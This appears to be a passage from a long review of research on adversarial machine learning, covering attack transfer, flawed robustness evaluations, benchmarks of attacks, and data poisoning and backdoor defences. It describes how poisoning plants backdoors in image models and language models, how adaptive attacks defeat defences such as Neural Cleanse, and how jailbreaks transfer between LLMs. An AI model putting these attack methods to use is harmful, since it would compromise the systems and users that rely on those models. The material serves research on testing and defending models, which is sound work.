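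The condition is not enough. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the width of a network while keeping its architecture and training procedure fixed. Demontis supervised the work and is its corresponding author. The researchers built ten sizes each of a plain network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and of a residual network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The largest had far more parameters than they needed to fit the training data.

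The wider networks made fewer errors under attack, even where the extra width no longer improved accuracy on unmodified images. Earlier studies had disagreed about this, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that some of the attacks had failed. They ran a second, more varied set of attacks and checked the first for known faults. The trend remained and they found no faults, though they tested only 1,000 images per dataset.

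This contradicts the wording of the earlier advice, because the 2018 paper gives the number of neurons as an example of what controls complexity. But it is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the simple and complex neural networks had the same number of neurons and differed only in the penalty on their weights.

The results of the two papers are easier to reconcile in terms of S. In the first paper, stronger regularisation reduced the input gradients. In the second, Gupta and colleagues estimated the maximum rate at which each network's outputs could change with its input, which is closely related to S. One estimate, based on sampling points around the test images, was lower for the more robust networks in two of the three architectures. The other, a theoretical upper limit, was too loose to show a trend. Designers would do better to judge a model by measuring how sharply it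 responds to small changes in its input than by its number of parameters.

### Which measures still predict transfer

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation most directly. They trained image classifiers in many different ways, used them as surrogates against fixed targets, and correlated the success of the attacks with properties of the surrogates. Success had correlations of 0.59 to 0.92 with gradient similarity (R) and 0.41 to 0.77 with smoothness, meaning how little the gradient changes around an input. Together the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. The surrogate's accuracy hardly mattered among models that were all fairly accurate.

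V was meant to measure something close to smoothness, since a smoother loss has fewer small peaks. But making a surrogate smoother doesn't always help. Mild adversarial training produced better surrogates than ordinary training, while strong adversarial training produced smoother models that were worse surrogates, because their gradients no longer resembled the target's. Zhang and colleagues say this "weakens" the rule that simpler surrogates transfer better.

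Training surrogates for both properties raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on Alibaba's commercial image service from 52% with an ordinary surrogate to 93%, but on Amazon's only from 13% to 28%. These figures come from a generous test in which each pixel could change by up to 16 of its 255 levels and any wrong answer counted as success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this common test can overestimate transferability, and that success falls sharply when the allowed change is smaller or the attacker must produce a chosen answer.

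Newer studies also give mixed support to the rule about simple surrogates. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and found that the versions with the strongest bias towards simple functions made the best surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer to a wider range of architectures than attacks built on standard ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compared only defended surrogates and found no clear relationship between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks on it transferred, but it sampled only ten models and could easily have missed a moderate effect. All three results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that some smoothing helps transfer but too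 much reduces it.

R has held up better, but the linear formula behind it has clear limits. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 networks based on the wiring of a fly's visual system with a few small convolutional networks. The average cosine was 0.14 between fly networks and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With equal budgets, attacks transferred more often between the fly networks, 61% of the time against 50%, as R would predict. When the budget was instead scaled to the smallest perturbation that fooled each surrogate, they transferred less often between the fly networks, 15% against 29%. R can therefore rank surrogates only if they have the same ε. Under the linear approximation, a negative cosine should also mean that a transferred attack lowers the target's loss, but attacks between the convolutional networks succeeded 50% of the time with an average cosine of −0.08.

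The effect of ε is also less simple than in the formula. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, increasing the budget ε sixteenfold raised the success of transferred attacks on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Success needn't rise in proportion to the loss, but a designer couldn't predict a security evaluation curve for transferred attacks from the formula alone.

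S has been tested less. Zhang and colleagues kept each target fixed and varied the surrogate, so their correlations can't be used to compare how vulnerable different targets are.

Researchers still use gradient alignment with large multimodal models, which take both images and text. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) treats a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part shared with other models, which helps an attack transfer, and a part specific to the surrogate, which doesn't help and lies mostly in the fine detail of the image.

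Whether an attack transfers also depends on where the attacker intervenes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the intermediate numbers it computes from the input. Two networks can give identical answers while representing their inputs differently. An attack on the input then works equally well on both, but an attack on one network's representation may have no effect on the other.

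In their simplest mathematical case, the share of the damage that carries over is again a cosine, this time between directions in the two representations. If the representations have 1,000 dimensions and are randomly rotated relative to each other, the average size of that cosine is about 0.025. Consistent with this, in their experiments on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, attacks on representations transferred only when the models' representations were closely aligned.

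For large language models, more evidence supports similarity between representations than R as a predictor of transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found that attacks on safety training transferred more predictably between models that represented ordinary prompts similarly, especially among the larger models. Gradients seem to be a less reliable guide. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) found only a noisy relationship between attack success and the cosine similarity of predicted and true gradients, but that test used a single model with 7 billion parameters and did not measure transfer.

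## Why she distrusts many claims of robustness

An attack can fail because the model is strong or because the attack is weak, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector looked strong in 2013 because their attack was weak. Demontis and her co-authors think weak attacks often make models look more robust than they are, and several of their papers are about testing attacks.

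*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail against a vulnerable model. Demontis is fourth of its seven authors, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. Guidelines for testing defences already existed, but other researchers had found 13 defences, published after the guidelines, whose robustness was overestimated. Pintor and colleagues think the guidelines were too hard to apply by hand, so they give each failure an indicator that a program can compute.

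### Six ways to fail

The attacks they examine use the same gradient-following loop as the evasion attacks in the transfer study. It can go wrong at several points:

- The gradient is missing. Part of the model may have no usable derivative, or its numbers may become so extreme that the gradient comes out as zero. The indicator checks for a zero gradient or an error. The fix is to run the model as it is but, when calculating the gradient, to pretend that the awkward part returns its input unchanged.
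- The gradient is mostly noise. Some defences add randomness or make the loss jagged, so following the gradient leads nowhere useful. The indicator samples 100 points very close to the input and checks whether the loss differs by 10% or more on average. Averaging the loss over many random variations smooths out the noise.
- The program loses its own result. It returns the last input it tried, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the four most widely used attack libraries, in their versions of PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard form of the loop. The indicator looks for an earlier success, and the fix is to keep the best input.
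- The attack stops too soon. The indicator checks whether the last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement. If they did, the tester should use more steps or larger ones.
- The attack ignores the defence. The tester attacks a copy of the model without its defensive part, then tries the result on the real model. The indicator picks out inputs that fool only the copy. The fix is an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence it must defeat.
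- The attack gets stuck where the loss is flat. To detect this, the tester removes the perturbation budget. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always turn it into a picture of something else, so if the attack still fails, the attack is at fault. The fix is to give it a different loss to optimise.

The last two fixes are the hardest to automate, because someone has to understand the defence and work out how to get past it.

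### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences and corrected the attacks accordingly. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

| Defence | How it works | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Pushes the network's outputs to extremes | 95% | 1% |
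| k-Winners-Take-All | Makes the loss jagged | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Alters each image at random | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines several networks | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detects attacked inputs | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses each image first | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Rejects unusual inputs | 75% | 3% |

Some of the mistakes were simple. The original test of ensemble diversity used only 10 steps of PGD, and with 100 steps robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. The JPEG defence had been tested by attacking the network without the compression. Testing k-Winners-Take-All properly took more work, including averaging over 2,000 random points, and two indicators still fired afterwards, so even the resulting 9% robust accuracy may be too high. The researchers also scrutinised deep neural rejection, although Angelo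 Sotgiu, a co-author of the paper, had led the work on it.

Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defences because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were flawed, and they used only 100 test images for each model, so the table doesn't show how often published evaluations are wrong. They wanted to see whether the indicators would have detected the problems. They also tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired for either. The adversarially trained network kept 48% robust accuracy, so the method doesn't reject every defence.

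Even a better standard attack can miss a defence's weakness. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left defensive distillation with 99% robust accuracy when it used one common loss and 0% when it used another. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the first loss reduced accuracy to 3%, while the second left it at 68%. A tester who used only one of these losses would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the defences.

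The researchers then ran both versions of APGD on six further image classifiers from leading conferences and measured robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack failed on all ten images checked for one model and on two to five for the others. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to look for stronger attacks, but they don't show how far the accuracies would fall.

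They also caution that the indicators detect only known failures. If none fires, a stronger attack may still exist, just as a program that passes its tests may still have bugs.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack more directly by creating evasions for it to find. For each test image, they keep all of a network except its last layer and train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered by the full budget ε. Every copy in the second group is a successful evasion by construction, so an effective attack should find one. A random search of about the same length measures how hard the task is.

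The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Here too, an attack that passes may still miss evasions that are harder to find than the planted ones. The results, obtained with a different method, support the Cagliari group's suspicion, although Carlini worked on both papers.

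### Comparing the attacks

Since the quality of the attack matters so much, testers need to know which attacks are good. New attacks usually come with a comparison that favours them, often made on different models or with more computation. In *AttackBench* (AAAI 2025), Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, including gradient calculations. The benchmark keeps the best result found within that limit, which avoids the bug of returning the last input instead of the best one.

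The score comes from the area under the security evaluation curve. A strong attack makes accuracy fall quickly as ε grows, so it leaves a small area. For each image, the researchers take the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found, and from these they draw the curve of a combined "best" attack. An attack's score on one model is

(ρ ε₀ − A) / (ρ ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. A is the area left by the attack being scored and A* the area left by the best one, both measured up to ε₀.

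Suppose ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, the attack leaves an area of 0.3 and the best attack leaves 0.2. The score is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The score would be 1 for an attack that matched the best one on every image and 0 for one that never succeeded within ε₀. The final score is the average over the models.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who programmed it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its creators' code but only 26% in ART, a popular library. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. Part of this gap therefore comes from the benchmark's limit on passes. But on ImageNet, with two other kinds of budget, the original code scored only 36% and 39%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which uses a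 different loss, scored 96% and 97%.

"Best" in this scheme means only the best of the attacks tested. If all 102 implementations missed the same weakness in a model, the benchmark wouldn't reveal it, and mediocre attacks would get high scores. Cinà and colleagues ran nearly all the attacks with default settings and included only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. Their ranking is useful for choosing a first attack, but it can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence. Some of the winners are the researchers' own work. Cinà led the development of σ-zero, which ranked first among attacks that change few pixels, and Jérôme Rony led the development of DDN, which ranked first among attacks with a limit on Euclidean length. The team has published its code, so others can check the ranking.

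### Robustness as a legal duty

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the benchmark for a wider audience and connect it to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. They warn that if someone tests a system with a weak attack and certifies it, the certificate may be invalid and users may rely on a model that is easy to fool.

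An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The concern is still reasonable, because a company that picks its own attack has an incentive to pick a weak one, and the difference between 90.9% and 26% shows that it could do so without knowing.

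### Poisoning: not there yet

Tests of defences against poisoning are worse. Cinà and colleagues' article on poisoning in *Computer* is subtitled "Are We There Yet?", and they answer no. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a longer survey for which Demontis is the corresponding author, contains many of the details behind that answer. It covers about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, mostly for image classifiers.

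Many of the attacks rely on unrealistic assumptions. Some indiscriminate attacks on neural networks require control of almost the entire training set, so their success is hardly surprising. Some targeted attacks are prepared for one exact image and then tested on that same image. In practice, the attacker may not have that image, because a camera would capture the object in different light or from a different angle. The survey recommends testing attacks in which the attacker controls only a small share of the data and knows less about the system.

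Carefully optimised poisoning also requires a lot of computation. It involves inverting a matrix, which made it impractical for neural networks in the transfer study. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with the square, so doubling a model's size multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four. This limits attackers, but it also prevents designers from running the strongest attack on a large model, so they don't know how well the model would resist it.

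Other attacks need less computation but have their own weaknesses. In feature collision, the attacker alters an image of a parrot until the network's representation of it is nearly the same as its representation of one chosen image of a dog. A classifier trained on these representations then classifies the dog as a parrot. The attack fails if the victim retrains the whole network, because the representations change.

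Only about one in six of the backdoor defences in the survey had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Around fifty were designed for visible patches, such as stickers, but only eleven for triggers that are natural features of a scene or object. These counts date from 2022, but caution is still warranted because a defence tuned to stickers may be useless against other triggers.

The researchers regard the shortage of adaptive attacks as the most pressing problem. For example, Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, looks for the smallest change that makes a model classify any dog as a parrot. In a clean model, this change is scattered over most of the image, but in a backdoored one it looks like the sticker. An attacker who knows this can add correctly labelled training images that carry the sticker, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. The survey lists only four papers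 with attacks designed to break poisoning defences, and the ones on backdoors mostly break the same few defences. The researchers suggest developing indicators of failure for poisoning as well.

In the *Computer* article, Cinà and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures until the defences improve. Only trusted people should be able to change or approve training data. The organisation should monitor the system to spot attacks early and trace their cause. It should also keep an audit trail of who handled which data, so that it can remove a malicious user's access. This advice is sensible for a company that labels its own data, but much harder to follow when training a model on text from millions of websites.

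Research on large language models makes the problem look more urgent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The required share of poisoned data therefore shrank as the training set grew. The backdoor they mainly studied did little more than make a model produce gibberish, but the attack didn't need the computationally demanding optimisation. The survey is right to advise assuming a small share, but for large models the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure of the attacker's capability than a percentage.

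### Does her own defence pass?

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which Demontis supervised, proposes a way to train a clean model on poisoned data. The group already knew that adaptive attacks were a problem, since *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a defence specifically against adaptive backdoor attacks.

The new method needs ten trusted images per class and makes two checks. First, it averages the features of each class's trusted images into a prototype, and trains on an image only if its label matches the prototype that best fits it. Second, it gives each image a weight between 1 and −1, depending on how close its features are to those of the trusted images. A negative weight makes the model unlearn the image.

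Each check catches poisoned images that the other misses. AdapBlend, one of the three main test attacks, adds correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, the same trick that defeats Neural Cleanse. The model then learns the backdoor more slowly, so it stays clean long enough for the label check to work. Used alone, the label check caught at least 95% of AdapBlend's poisoned images but no more than 7% in the other two attacks. The second check caught at least 91% in those two, but only 7% of AdapBlend's when 0.3% of the training data was poisoned.

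With both checks, accuracy stayed above 90% and the backdoors worked less than 2% of the time on two image collections, whether 0.3% or 5% of the data was poisoned. Each of eight rival defences failed badly against at least one of the three attacks. The method also stopped four further attacks, including one on speech recognition. These tests were much broader than those the survey found for most defences.

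But the attacker in these comparisons doesn't know how the defence works. AdapBlend is adaptive only against older defences that rely on poisoned images standing out. In the September 2025 version, Guo and colleagues say an appendix covers an attack by someone with full knowledge of their method. In a later revision, they again announce an adaptive attack but don't describe it or give a result. On the evidence in that revision, the defence doesn't meet the standard that Demontis and her co-authors set for others.

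An attacker who knew about both checks could vary how many correctly labelled images have the trigger, looking for a number large enough to hide the poison from the second check but too small to slow the learning of the backdoor. Such a number may not exist, but tests with fixed attacks can't rule it out.
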